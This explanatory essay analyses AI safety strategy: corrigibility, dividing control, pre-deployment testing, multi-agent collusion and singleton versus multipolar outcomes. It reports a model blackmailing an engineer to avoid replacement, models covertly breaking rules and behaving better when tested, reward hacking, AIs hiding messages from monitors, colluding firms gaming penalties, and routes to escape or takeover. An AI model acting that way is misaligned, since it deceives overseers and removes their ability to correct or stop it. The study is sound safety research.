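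Suppose a system estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to people and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks a human who always knows which plans are good, the good plans go ahead and the human stops the bad ones, so the expected value is 6. If the human is wrong 30% of the time, the expected value of asking falls to 3, which is still more than the 2 from going ahead without asking.

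The result changes as the system grows more confident. If it is 90% sure of the plan, going ahead is worth 8 and asking the same human is worth 6. In this example, asking is better only while the system's confidence in the plan is below the human's reliability, which is 70%. A superintelligence would be very confident about many things and would rate human judgement poorly, perhaps correctly. If its confidence were misplaced, people would most need to stop it when its own estimates gave it no reason to let them.

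Corrigibility could instead be a fixed trait that doesn't depend on uncertainty. Researchers at MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would allow a shutdown without trying to cause one. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compares the task to training a system that is otherwise good at arithmetic to say that 222 + 222 = 555. This might work on the problems in the training set, but the exception would probably fail on harder ones, because it contradicts everything else the system has learned. He considers corrigibility less hopeless than CEV, but still unworkable.

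Success also has a drawback, because an obedient system won't resist its owner on moral grounds, whereas an AI with good values might push back as an honest adviser would. Forethought expects companies to prefer AIs whose moral judgements are predictable, partly from fear of losing control, and wants researchers to pursue good values and corrigibility together. It also suggests giving AIs a sound way of reflecting on moral questions. An AI may correct a slightly wrong method of reflection, but it is more likely to try to preserve slightly wrong values. The people who can still correct the system would, however, have to tell moral growth from a fault.

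Corrigibility must keep working as the system becomes stronger than the people who oversee it. As long as they can shut it down even if it resists, they have some protection if training has failed to make it corrigible. Once it can prevent a shutdown, they can turn it off only if it cooperates.

If a system strong enough to take over the world obeys five people, those five people are the singleton, even if the system is perfectly corrigible. Corrigibility therefore improves the odds of a good outcome only if the controllers are more likely to use the system well than the system is to have good values of its own. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of having good values and a 60% chance of being corrigible, in which case the outcome depends on the controllers. If the controllers have a 70% chance of using it well, the chance of a good outcome is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%. If they have only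 a 20% chance, it is 24%, which is worse than the 30% without any corrigibility.

### Keeping the controllers in check

A method that makes an all-powerful system obey would work just as well for a dictator. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future*, compares this problem to the one faced by James Madison and the other framers of the US Constitution, who needed a government that could control the people and would also control itself. Their main goal was to avoid tyranny rather than design a perfect ruler, so they gave officials no more power than their jobs required, set institutions against each other and accepted that this would make government slower.

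The first task is to check whether the AI secretly serves someone. Forethought recommends requiring AIs to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, testing them thoroughly, and making security strict enough to limit even senior executives' access. Testers could pose as different officials and give the same illegal order, to see whether the system obeys any of them. But this test would miss a loyalty triggered by a signal the testers don't know. Controlling who can change the training is therefore probably more useful than examining the finished system. These controls must be in place before AIs start training their successors, since they could pass a loyalty on.

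Authority over the system can also be divided. Forethought suggests that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that more than one branch of government oversee it. Suppose five bodies each hold a key, four must agree before the system does anything drastic, and any one can halt it. If a plotter has an independent 10% chance of capturing each body, the chance of capturing at least four is about 0.05%, compared with 10% if one body held all the power. However, the plotter has a 41% chance of capturing at least one, which would be enough to keep halting the system in an emergency. The five bodies also may not be independent, for instance if one president appoints all their heads.

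Dividing authority may have another disadvantage. Forethought considers a model in which the value of the future is the product of how well people do on several separate challenges, so one bad failure removes most of the value. Suppose there are five challenges, each handled by a different group with a 60% chance of getting it right. The chance that all five go right is about 8%. A single decision-maker with a 50% chance of getting everything right would do far better by this measure, despite doing worse on average on each challenge. But that decision-maker would also have a 50% chance of getting everything wrong. The argument appeals most to people with the ambitious aim, and people who mainly want to avoid disaster have little reason to accept it. Forethought adds that people who gather power because they consider themselves responsible may be wrong about themselves.

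Who controls the system also affects whether others will accept its rule. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that principles for AI are legitimate only if the people they affect have had the right to discuss and influence them. They report concern that the groups who write such principles don't represent everyone affected. Legitimacy also has a practical use, because if officials and engineers all know the procedure for a valid order, they can recognise an invalid one and refuse it.

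Countries and groups that would not control the singleton may want binding promises of a share in its power and benefits. Forethought imagines the United States promising to share both and to respect China's sovereignty, in return for China letting the United States develop superintelligence alone. Forethought argues that this would also serve American interests, because 80% of a very large pie is better than an 80% chance of the whole. The two are equal on average, but anyone who mainly wants safety and comfort should prefer the certain share.

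A promise to share could also lower the risk of war. The Foresight Institute warns that a country has a reason to attack first if it believes a rival is about to take over the world, even if the takeover is impossible.

The others must secure such a promise while they can still bargain. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have essential or nearly essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, and Forethought expects this to give them considerable power early in an intelligence explosion. But a singleton that could make its own chips might ignore any agreement it had signed. The others would therefore need some control built into the system itself, such as their own keys, and would have to verify that the keys worked.

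Permanent promises risk lock-in, so Forethought recommends laws and institutions that expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under temporary agreements, which helped to persuade other countries to join. Talks on permanent agreements started after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later. Under a singleton, an expiry date limits the ruling group only if someone outside that group can refuse to renew.

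### Evidence before the point of no return

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that alignment is dangerous mainly because people have to get it right on the "first critical try", the first time a system is strong enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He believes people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Without one, they would need to learn which simple ideas work by failing repeatedly, as engineers usually do, and he thinks they won't get that chance.

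A singleton makes this worse because the most important question is what it will do when nobody can stop it. Developers can simulate that situation, but the system may recognise the simulation.

Tests on weaker systems can still reveal a great deal. Researchers trained an AI to get a high score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and it went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. This simple test showed that a system can score well without doing what its designers intended. In a study by de Witt and colleagues that the Foresight Institute describes, an AI had bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not allowed to reveal. When asked about the shares, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, which another AI decoded as investment advice. If one AI is used to monitor another, the two might therefore pass messages that a human would miss.

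Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, described a staged test in which the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of trials, even when told that its replacement would share its values. This shows that training hadn't made the model reliably accept replacement. The figure doesn't show how often the model would attempt blackmail in ordinary use, because Anthropic had built the scenario to leave it few other options.

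OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had more success later that year. They trained two models to reason about a set of rules against secretly breaking instructions or hiding information. In their tests, the rate of such behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models became more likely to notice that they were being tested, and the researchers found that noticing made them behave better, so the true improvement may be smaller. Even at 0.4%, a system that made a million comparable decisions would misbehave about 4,000 times.

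How much a passed test should reassure you depends on how often the test would catch a system that was hiding bad aims. Suppose you start with a 50% chance that a system is hiding bad aims, and honest systems always pass. If the test catches 90% of the dishonest ones, a pass lowers the chance to 9%. If it catches half, a pass lowers the chance to 33%. If a dishonest system can always recognise the test and so pass it, the chance stays at 50%.

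Yudkowsky expects tests to catch less as systems improve. Behaving well to deceive developers is a problem that appears only above a certain level of ability. If it appears about as early as a typical problem, around half of the other problems will first appear in systems that can already hide them. Training a system to satisfy a detector of bad thoughts also partly trains it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses.

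His main historical example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for a long time human behaviour largely served that end. Then people developed contraception and much other technology in a short burst, and their behaviour no longer matched what selection favoured. He fears that a sudden gain in AI ability could likewise break many safeguards at once. The comparison is only partly convincing, because AI developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their results and plan for the next stage.

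They can also use AI to help with the inspection. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe methods that break a difficult judgement into parts small enough for a person to assess, and another in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Yudkowsky replies that a plan a human could fully check would be too weak to stop other developers from building a dangerous AI. Whether he is right depends on how far people can extend their judgement with help from systems they already trust.

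These methods are more likely to work if ability grows gradually, because each generation then resembles the one people have already tested. If a successor takes three to six months to train, a two-year takeoff would allow between four and eight rounds of testing. If it takes a few hours, developers would have to pause training to test anything properly. A developer with a seven-week lead could pause for about seven weeks before its closest rival caught up.

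## Safety work for a world of many powerful agents

If several powerful AIs share the world, the result could be bad even if each one is aligned with its owner. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Competing AI booking services have learned to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their own users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices because demand looks high. Fully booked restaurants have empty tables, and hundreds of people go without dinner, although every system did what its owner wanted.

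Game theorists call the simplest version of this problem a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two assistants, A and B, each serve one owner, and each can book either one table or several. In each pair of numbers, the first is how good the evening is for A's owner and the second is how good it is for B's.

| | B's assistant books one | B's assistant books several |
|---|---|---|
| **A's assistant books one** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
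| **A's assistant books several** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's owner does better with several bookings whatever B's assistant does, because 6 is more than 4 and 1 is more than 0. The same is true for B's owner, so two faithful assistants both make phantom bookings, and each owner gets 1 when both could have had 4.

Aligning the assistants more closely with their owners would only make them choose phantom bookings more reliably. Assistants that cared equally about both owners would book one table each, because that gives the highest total, 8. But a customer who switched from a fair assistant to a selfish one would go from 4 to 6, so companies would struggle to sell the fair kind. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that aligning AI agents with different people doesn't prevent conflict when those people's interests diverge.

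Cooperation is easier if the assistants expect to meet again. Suppose each books one table until the other cheats, and makes phantom bookings from then on. If there is always a 50% chance of another evening, they will meet twice on average. An assistant that cooperates gets 4 each evening, so it can expect 8 in total. One that cheats at once gets 6 on the first evening and can expect 1 more after that, for a total of 7. If the chance of another evening is only 20%, the expected total is 6.25 for cheating and 5 for cooperating. The totals are equal when the chance is 40%. Much of the safety work for a world of many agents tries to create conditions in which a selfish agent does better by cooperating.

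### Many owners and many AIs

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify these situations by the number of people delegating a task and the number of AI systems receiving it, in that order. In single/single delegation, one person or one well-organised institution relies on one AI. Most work on corrigibility addresses this case. Coherent extrapolated volition is an attempt at multi/single delegation, in which many people share one AI. A company with a fleet of different AIs is an example of single/multi delegation, and the booking assistants are an example of multi/multi delegation.

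Critch and Krueger expect single/single delegation to become more complicated soon after it works. Outsiders will want a share of control over any system that powerful. Its creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they never really expected to succeed. They can also make money by selling copies, and rivals who see what the system can do will try to build their own. This prediction assumes that the first owner doesn't use the system to stop everyone else.

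With many developers, a danger can also arise from the combination of their work, even if each developer has tested its own work carefully and found nothing wrong. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, a group deploys an AI to manage an online service for training other AIs. People can stop this AI only because it lacks one important ability. Another group then publishes an algorithm that supplies the ability, and the AI finds it and becomes unstoppable.

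A dangerous AI might be made up of many systems. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider a "patchwork AGI", a network of narrower agents that can together do any task people routinely do. Businesses might assemble one without meaning to, because the best model is too expensive for most tasks and cheaper specialised agents can pass work to each other. One agent might search for a company's filings, another extract the figures, another analyse the trends, and a fourth assign the jobs and write the report.

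Nobody could align this system before its release, because nobody would have built it as one system. It might have no clear moment of arrival, or it might appear suddenly when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for tasks that a group of agents can complete but no member could complete alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working together.

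### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure according to what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. The examples and remedies in the table are illustrations.

| Failure | What happens | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to work together | Two rescue drones each leave a survivor to the other | Communication and shared conventions |
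| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Two assistants ruin each other's evening with phantom bookings | Promises that others can trust |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate when people want them to compete | Two sellers' AIs keep prices high | Monitoring and penalties |

A remedy for one failure can cause another. The drones need better communication, but better communication can also help sellers' AIs collude. Advice to "make AIs more cooperative" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which AIs should cooperate and who else their cooperation affects.

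Some failures depend less on the agents' goals than on how quickly they react to each other. Critch and Krueger's example is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which happened because competing traders' algorithms interacted in ways nobody had planned for. More capable AIs would interact in many more areas than share trading.

### Promises that other agents can trust

A binding promise can solve the booking problem in a single evening. Suppose A's assistant commits to booking one table if B's does the same, and several otherwise. If B's assistant can verify this commitment, it books one table, because its owner then gets 4 instead of 1.

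Verification is the hard part. Hammond and colleagues suggest research on AIs that can inspect or simulate each other. Complete openness would be risky, because an assistant that let a rival read its code might reveal its owner's secrets or a flaw the rival could attack. So Hammond and colleagues also list monitoring that protects privacy, which might let an agent prove that it will keep one promise without revealing anything else.

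But an AI that can make a believable promise can also make a believable threat. A's assistant could commit to making phantom bookings unless B's owner hands over something worth 2. B's owner would agree, because 4 minus 2 is better than 1, and A's owner would end up with 6. If both assistants made this threat at the same time and neither could back down, both owners would get 1. The remedies Hammond and colleagues propose include limiting how far AIs can commit themselves and giving humans a role in the decision.

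Human control makes an AI's promises less reliable, though. If an AI always accepts correction, its owner can tell it to break its word, and other agents will know this. A corrigible AI can therefore make a firm promise only if something also binds its owner, such as a contract with penalties. Work on corrigibility and commitment will conflict unless institutions hold owners to the promises their AIs make.

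Developers could start testing these skills now, but they mostly test each model by itself. Hammond and colleagues want tests of how well models cooperate and of whether a group can do something dangerous that no member can do alone.

### Identity, records and liability

Repeated meetings encourage cooperation only if agents recognise each other. An AI assistant that cheats and then returns under a new name loses nothing. People find it hard to change their identity, but an AI's operator can start a new copy in seconds.

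*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) summarises the plan in *Distributional AGI Safety*. The plan starts by giving each agent a permanent, unforgeable identifier. A tamper-proof ledger records what the agent does. Where possible, the terms of a task go into a smart contract, a program that checks whether the agent has kept to them. Agents can then earn reputations, and investigators can trace a harm to its source.

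Someone must also pay for the harm. If a hundred agents each contributed a small step, it may be hard to hold any of them responsible. A fine wouldn't deter an AI that doesn't care about money, so the law would usually have to hold the owner liable. Owners would then have a reason to avoid agents with bad records.

Tomašev and colleagues combine these ideas into four layers of defence: rules for the market in which agents trade, basic safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market would be partly or fully cut off from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and a person would check their work before it affected anything outside.

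If each layer independently stopped 80% of dangerous actions, only 0.16% would get past all four, but if a shared flaw made them all miss the same actions, 20% would get through. The human checks would also make agents less valuable, because much of their value lies in acting faster than a person can. A company that skipped the checks could undercut the others, so the regulations would have to require every company to use them.

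### A written ban compared with fines

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), the theoretical companion to the paper by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, argues that agents that each pass an audit can still drift into collusion once they interact. It proposes a "governance graph", a public set of rules that defines an agent's possible standings, such as "warned" or "fined", the evidence that moves it from one standing to another, and how it can return to good standing.

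Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated market based on an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues. Two AI-run firms repeatedly decide how much of two goods to produce. In the earlier experiment, one firm could make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. The price of each good was 100 minus half the number of units of it on sale.

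If the firms compete under those conditions, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other. The price is about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper good, it makes 60 units, charges 70 and earns 1,800, so customers pay more for fewer units. A firm that broke this arrangement could gain 200 by selling 20 units of its rival's good, but it would lose about 356 in every later round of renewed competition. The firms can therefore divide the market without communicating because each expects to meet the other again, which is also why the booking assistants might learn to behave.

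To make collusion unprofitable, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the condition

p × S ≥ G,

where G is the extra profit from collusion, p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, and S is the expected cost of that penalty. The lowest fine in their experiment was 35% of a round's profit, which is 630 for a firm earning 1,800. If that were the whole penalty, the chance of a fine would have to be at least 56% to cancel a gain of 356. For the highest fine, the full 1,800, a 20% chance would be enough.

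The experiment compared three versions of the market. In the first, the AIs were told only to seek profit. In the second, their instructions also included a written ban on collusion. In the third, a simple program looked for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating the market for a good, and another program issued warnings, then fines, then temporary suspensions from the market. A firm that went back to competing could earn credits that reduced its penalties. The AIs were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with a copy of itself and with each of the others. Each version ran 90 times.

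| Version | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Average score, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50% | 71% | 3.1 |
| Written ban | 44% | 69% | 3.0 |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 6% | 24% | 1.8 |

The written ban made almost no difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Minis colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced the average score in all six pairings, but mostly by correcting the firms repeatedly. The firms received 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one penalty, so the published rules alone rarely stopped a firm from trying to collude.

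The experiment is good evidence that penalties influence these models more than a paragraph of instructions does. It is much weaker evidence about an AI whose training has given it a settled dislike of cheating customers. The scoring also favoured the penalties, because the researchers measured collusion by the same two signs the monitoring program looked for, domination of a good and specialisation by each firm. If firms had found another way to keep prices high, the penalties would still have been counted as a success. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms leaves out contracts, private information and new competitors.

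### Agents too strong to punish

The simulated firms had no way to attack, bribe or deceive the program that fined them, but a powerful AI might. Suppose it had a 90% chance of blocking any penalty. Even if the monitors caught it every time, a fine of 1,800 would then cost it only 180 on average, less than the 356 it gains from collusion. Institutions can constrain an agent only as long as the other agents can overpower it, and an agent that expects to escape their control soon has little reason to care about its reputation.

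Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, are more hopeful. They describe large corporations and states as existing superintelligences, and point out that civilisation has largely survived them. This is only mildly reassuring, because corporations and states are made up of people who can resign, leak documents or refuse orders, and because a state can't quickly copy itself onto another continent.

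Peterson and colleagues treat secure computing as a precondition for everything else they propose, since an AI that can break into the computers that enforce a rule can ignore the rule. They say most of the necessary techniques have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, such as giving each program only the permissions its task requires. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has a mathematical proof of its security and withstood a simulated attack by experts. Such a proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, provided the hardware works as the proof assumes.

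It is difficult to get anyone to use such systems. According to Peterson and colleagues, a security method that costs even 3% more than the insecure alternative is very unlikely to spread. They suggest growing secure systems inside the existing ones until the old ones become unnecessary, much as personal computers developed alongside mainframes before replacing them.

A secure platform doesn't protect careless software built on it. Attackers took about $60 million in digital currency from the DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum network, although Ethereum itself worked as designed. Ethereum's users then recovered the money by changing the system, but this also showed that enough people acting together could override rules that were supposed to be automatic.

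An AI might also get past secure software by persuading a person to let it out. Peterson and colleagues think it implausible that people would be so gullible. They seem too confident, since ordinary fraudsters regularly trick employees into revealing passwords.

### When AIs cooperate against people

The most serious objection to teaching AIs to cooperate is that they may cooperate in ways that harm people. METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of AI agents had acted together in a real intrusion that July. Yudkowsky fears an extreme version of this problem, in which superintelligences make deals that leave humanity out.

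Human law deals with a milder version of this problem by choosing which agreements to enforce. A court will enforce a contract to deliver wheat but not a contract between two mills to fix its price, so the mills have to rely on each other's word. People could treat AIs the same way, by helping to enforce only the agreements that AIs record publicly.

This would work only while AIs needed that help. If two AIs could privately read each other's code and confirm that each would keep its word, they could do without courts. Private inspection may be the most dangerous of the cooperative skills, even though it is one of the best ways to prevent a war between AIs. Safer research would look for promises that people can check as easily as the AIs can.

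AIs could also hide their agreements in ordinary behaviour. A seller that cuts its output by exactly 3% every Monday might be responding to demand or sending a signal. Monitors, like the program in the market experiment, can punish results such as high prices without proving that anyone agreed to them. But they will sometimes punish innocent firms, and can punish only the results that someone thought to measure.

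### Giving people something to trade

Peterson and colleagues argue that civilisation already serves human interests, imperfectly, because so much of it consists of voluntary exchange. People enter an exchange only if they expect to benefit, so exchange tends to make them better off without harming others, and no designer has to decide what humanity ultimately wants. Peterson and colleagues would rather release many AIs at once, serving different people and limited by checks and balances, than search for the right goals for a single ruler. However, even honest AIs might stop dealing with people who had nothing to offer.

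But trade protects only people who have something to trade. Most people live by selling their work, and Peterson and colleagues expect human skills to lose nearly all their economic value once AI fully surpasses them. Owners of capital would earn enormous returns in a very fast-growing economy, but many people own no capital.

Peterson and colleagues propose "Inheritance Day", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler. On a chosen day, everyone alive would receive an equal, tradeable share of the unclaimed resources of space. Nobody would have to give up anything they already own, which should reduce political opposition. Split equally among eight billion people, the sun's output would give each person roughly 2,000 times as much power as the whole world uses today. Because hardly anyone has experience of managing such wealth, Peterson and colleagues would keep most of it in trust and release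 it gradually.

A share in the sun is worth something only if the agents who can reach the sun respect the owner's claim. AIs that used the same property law as humans to trade with each other would have some reason to uphold it, but they could also keep it among themselves and stop applying it to humans. Colonial governments often protected settlers' property while taking land from the people who already lived there. Inheritance Day therefore looks more like a way to preserve human bargaining power than to create it, and it would have to happen while people could still enforce the result.

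People can also lose the ability to look after their own interests. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a hospital where junior radiologists learn to read scans from an AI's annotations and senior ones fall out of practice. The doctors confirm what the AI suggests, the AI learns from their confirmations, and eventually nobody can spot its errors. Someone who owned a great deal but depended on AIs for every judgement would be easy to cheat. Trivedi and colleagues want developers to measure how an AI affects its users' skills when they test it.

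### Agreements between states

States that don't want a war face a different problem from the booking assistants. Suppose two states each value peace at 10, striking first at 6 and being struck at 0. Both would choose peace if they trusted each other. But a state that sees a 50% chance of being attacked expects only 5 from waiting, so it strikes first, as it would at any chance above 40%.

Inspection helps by reducing suspicion. If an inspection catches 90% of states preparing to strike, passing it would lower a rival's suspicion from 50% to about 9%, by the same arithmetic as for tests of an AI's hidden aims. Waiting would then be worth about 9, and neither state would have a reason to attack.

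Satellites can spot much of what goes into a nuclear weapons programme. Peterson and colleagues warn that biological weapons and future nanotechnology would need far closer monitoring, because a few people in a small laboratory could make them. AI falls somewhere in between, because a large data centre is hard to hide but nobody can tell from outside what its computers are doing.

Monitoring thorough enough to work could itself be used to oppress people. Peterson and colleagues prefer automatic monitors that keep what they find secret unless it meets conditions that everyone agreed on in advance. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, started a system somewhat like this, called ThinThread. It encrypted data about individuals, which officials could read only if a judge found probable cause to connect the person with a serious crime. The agency dropped ThinThread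 shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later replaced it with a similar system without those protections.

Peterson and colleagues also imagine rival states openly designing a shared defence system, made of monitors that watch each other, and switching it on at the same moment. This might remove the fear of a surprise attack, but a finished design could make the months before the system is switched on more dangerous. Any state that learned to build the system before its rivals did could use it against them, and fear of this would give every state a reason to strike first. Peterson and colleagues admit they see no simple answer. A working system would have what they call an effective monopoly of force, and so would be close to a singleton formed by treaty.

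### AIs trained as if they were alone

Trivedi and colleagues argue that the usual way of building AI makes all these problems worse. Developers train a model on fixed data, adjust it with a fixed scoring system and measure it on fixed tests. Unlike people, companies and other AIs, none of these changes in response to the model. Trivedi and colleagues call this approach solipsistic, after the philosophical idea that only one's own mind exists, and doubt that it will produce a cooperative superintelligence, however capable the resulting system is.

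They call one of its effects self-undermining. Suppose assistants learn from old data that a restaurant will hold a table for anyone who asks, so they book five tables for every one they need. A restaurant with 20 tables notices that four out of five bookings go unused and starts accepting 100 bookings. A booking then no longer guarantees a table, because the assistants exploited the pattern they had learned. On a night when only half the bookings go unused, 50 parties arrive for 20 tables.

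Trivedi and colleagues question whether even a very clever AI could predict how everyone would respond. They argue that no past data can describe a world in which this AI is at work, and that people may change their behaviour once they know someone is predicting it. They add that correct predictions wouldn't make an AI's decisions legitimate, because people in an open society expect to be able to challenge decisions that affect them.

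This argument is strongest when other agents can resist. A singleton that had disabled its rivals would have much less to fear from them and could ignore complaints about legitimacy. Trivedi and colleagues give good reasons to expect a solipsistic AI to do badly among equals, but those reasons don't show that it would fail to take control.

They also answer three alternative views, one of which is that a single well-aligned system would be easier to oversee than a crowd of AIs that might race, collude or reach deadlock. They accept that having many agents guarantees nothing. But they say a single system would still have to operate among people and institutions that respond to it, and nothing else could compensate if its alignment were slightly wrong. Their answer is reasonable for the systems companies sell today, but it doesn't settle whether many powerful agents would be safer than one.

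Another view is that competition will produce cooperative AI without special effort, because customers will abandon systems that behave badly. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the conditions under which competition rewards cooperation often fail for AIs, because operators can retrain a system or hide it behind a shell company. One study found that competition between groups made language models more cooperative, but its repeated prisoner's dilemma had those conditions built in.

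The last view is that researchers should wait for evidence, because AI hasn't yet caused a disastrous failure of coordination. Trivedi and colleagues point to pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high and recommendation systems that increased political polarisation. They also argue that by the time the harm is undeniable, society may depend too heavily on the technology to change it easily. Their evidence shows that interacting algorithms cause harm, but not that the harm will grow into a catastrophe.

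### What business and politics might supply anyway

A funder might still leave this work to others. Critch and Krueger consider the optimistic view that once people have AIs that reliably serve them, ordinary politics will be enough to coordinate their use. There are precedents for successful coordination. In 1973 scientists discovered that chemicals called CFCs damage the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had agreed on the Montreal Protocol to phase them out. Engineers also developed the internet's basic rules through an organisation with no formal hierarchy.

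The pessimistic view has examples too. In the First World War, generals had machine guns and poison gas but hadn't worked out how to fight a war that included them. Critch and Krueger also ask what would happen if half of humanity could suddenly think a thousand times faster. To those people, the fourteen years it took to agree on the Montreal Protocol would feel like fourteen thousand. Critch and Krueger recommend working out the technical problems before the world needs the answers, though they don't predict which view will prove right.

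Businesses will probably supply some of the safeguards. Companies that run markets for AI agents lose money to fraud, so they have good reason to pay for reliable identities, payment systems and records. They have much less reason to pay for protection against collusion. In the market experiment, the two firms' combined profit averaged about 79,800 with no rules and about 66,800 under enforcement, partly because they had to pay fines. No firm would volunteer for that 16% loss, and the customers who would benefit don't choose the AI.

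Governments' existing competition authorities might act against colluding AIs once the harm shows up in prices. Governments are less likely to develop inspection methods that a rival state would accept, or to secure a share of future wealth for people whose work still pays well. Those tasks look more neglected than secure payments, and they would take longest to finish if governments began only after powerful agents arrived.

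## Measures that change which outcome arrives

Besides preparing for both a singleton and a world of many, people can try to influence which one they get. One reason to try is that market rules for AI agents are little use if one agent takes over first, and work on a singleton's values may be wasted if no singleton ever forms. People can also influence what kind of singleton forms, if one does.

A measure that shifts probability from one outcome to the other changes the overall chance of success by the size of the shift times the difference between their success rates. Suppose a singleton is 30% likely, and humans do well in 40% of singletons and 60% of multipolar worlds. Their overall chance of doing well is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 54%. If a measure lowers the probability of a singleton to 20%, the overall chance rises by 0.1 × 0.2, or two percentage points, to 56%.

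That is a small gain from what might be a huge change in world politics, and it shrinks if you aren't sure which outcome is safer. If you think there is a 60% chance that multipolar worlds are 20 points better and a 40% chance that they are 20 points worse, the average difference is only 4 points, and the same measure gains 0.4 of a point.

Changing the kind of singleton could be worth more. If a singleton stayed 30% likely, but people secured a kind in which humans do well 60% of the time instead of 40%, the overall chance that humans do well would rise by 0.3 × 0.2, or six percentage points.

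### Four ways to cover every AI

Aligning one company's AI does not stop another company from building one carelessly. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call a safety method local if it affects one AI and global if it covers every AI on Earth. They sort the global methods into four groups, mostly by how many advanced AIs would exist in the end.

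The first group of measures, "no AI", would keep anyone from building AI. Governments could ban the work or restrict something it needs, such as chip factories, which numbered about 200 worldwide when the paper came out. More drastically, a nuclear-armed state could destroy unshielded electronics by detonating weapons high in the atmosphere. That might starve much of the world, and the survivors could rebuild the technology later. Turchin and colleagues reject the whole group because they think that giving up AI's benefits would be unethical and that the pressure to build it is too strong.

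"One AI" means that the first superintelligence prevents any others, which is a singleton by design. Dewey's sovereign AI would be an example.

In a "net of AIs", many AIs watch each other and jointly stop any member that starts to grow without limit, roughly as an immune system stops a cancer cell. AI projects would share their data and results so that none of them got far ahead. A project that stopped sharing would stand out, as German physicists did in 1939 when they stopped publishing on uranium. Turchin and colleagues call the result a "multipolar singleton", which is close to Cotton-Barratt's "cooperative singleton".

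The last group of measures, "humans inside AI", involves building the AI around people. It might start from an uploaded person or from people with brain implants, or a state might slowly hand its work to AI while keeping its citizens and laws. This approach could lead to one power or many. A single upload set to guard the world would be a singleton, while a dozen AI-states would make the world multipolar. Either way, a more powerful AI that no longer needed its human parts could emerge inside the system, so somebody would still have to police it.

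Turchin and colleagues lean towards limited AIs with built-in safeguards, sold so cheaply that few people would bother to build anything more dangerous. These AIs could also help to police other AIs. If every business ran on one seller's systems, that seller could become a singleton without attracting much notice, even though the plan looks multipolar.

### Changing the contest between AIs

If several power-seeking AIs appear, the odds of a lone winner depend on the contest between them. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, the leader wins if its attack takes less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend ways to make a lone winner less likely, and they tell readers who prefer a singleton to reverse each recommendation.

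Shortening the lag by a day has the same effect as shortening the defence time by a day or lengthening the attack time by a day. But some of these times may allow a larger change than others. In the earlier example with a 15-day lag, a 20-day attack and a 3-day defence, the leader's chance was 0.37. Shortening the lag by a week reduces it to about 0.06. Having a defence ready the moment takeoff ends reduces it only to about 0.20, because that removes only three days.

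Lags get shorter when more projects compete. Defences get faster if defenders have a head start, for instance from programs that find and repair software flaws automatically. Limiting every project's computing power would probably slow attacks, but it would also slow defences. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect measures like these to be fairly expensive and their effect to be unclear, and they think working on what the AIs believe and value may be more feasible.

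Suppose again that the leader values winning at 100, not attacking at 40 and a failed attack at 20, so it attacks if it sees more than a 25% chance of success. One proposal is to give AIs bounded goals, which more power can satisfy only up to a ceiling. If the ceiling cut the value of winning from 100 to 50, the leader would need more than a 67% chance of success to attack. Profitable trade with its rivals would also discourage an attack. If trade raised the value of not attacking from 40 to 60, with winning still worth 100, the leader would need more than a 50% chance.

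| What changes | To make many agents likelier | To make a singleton likelier | Side effect of favouring many |
|---|---|---|---|
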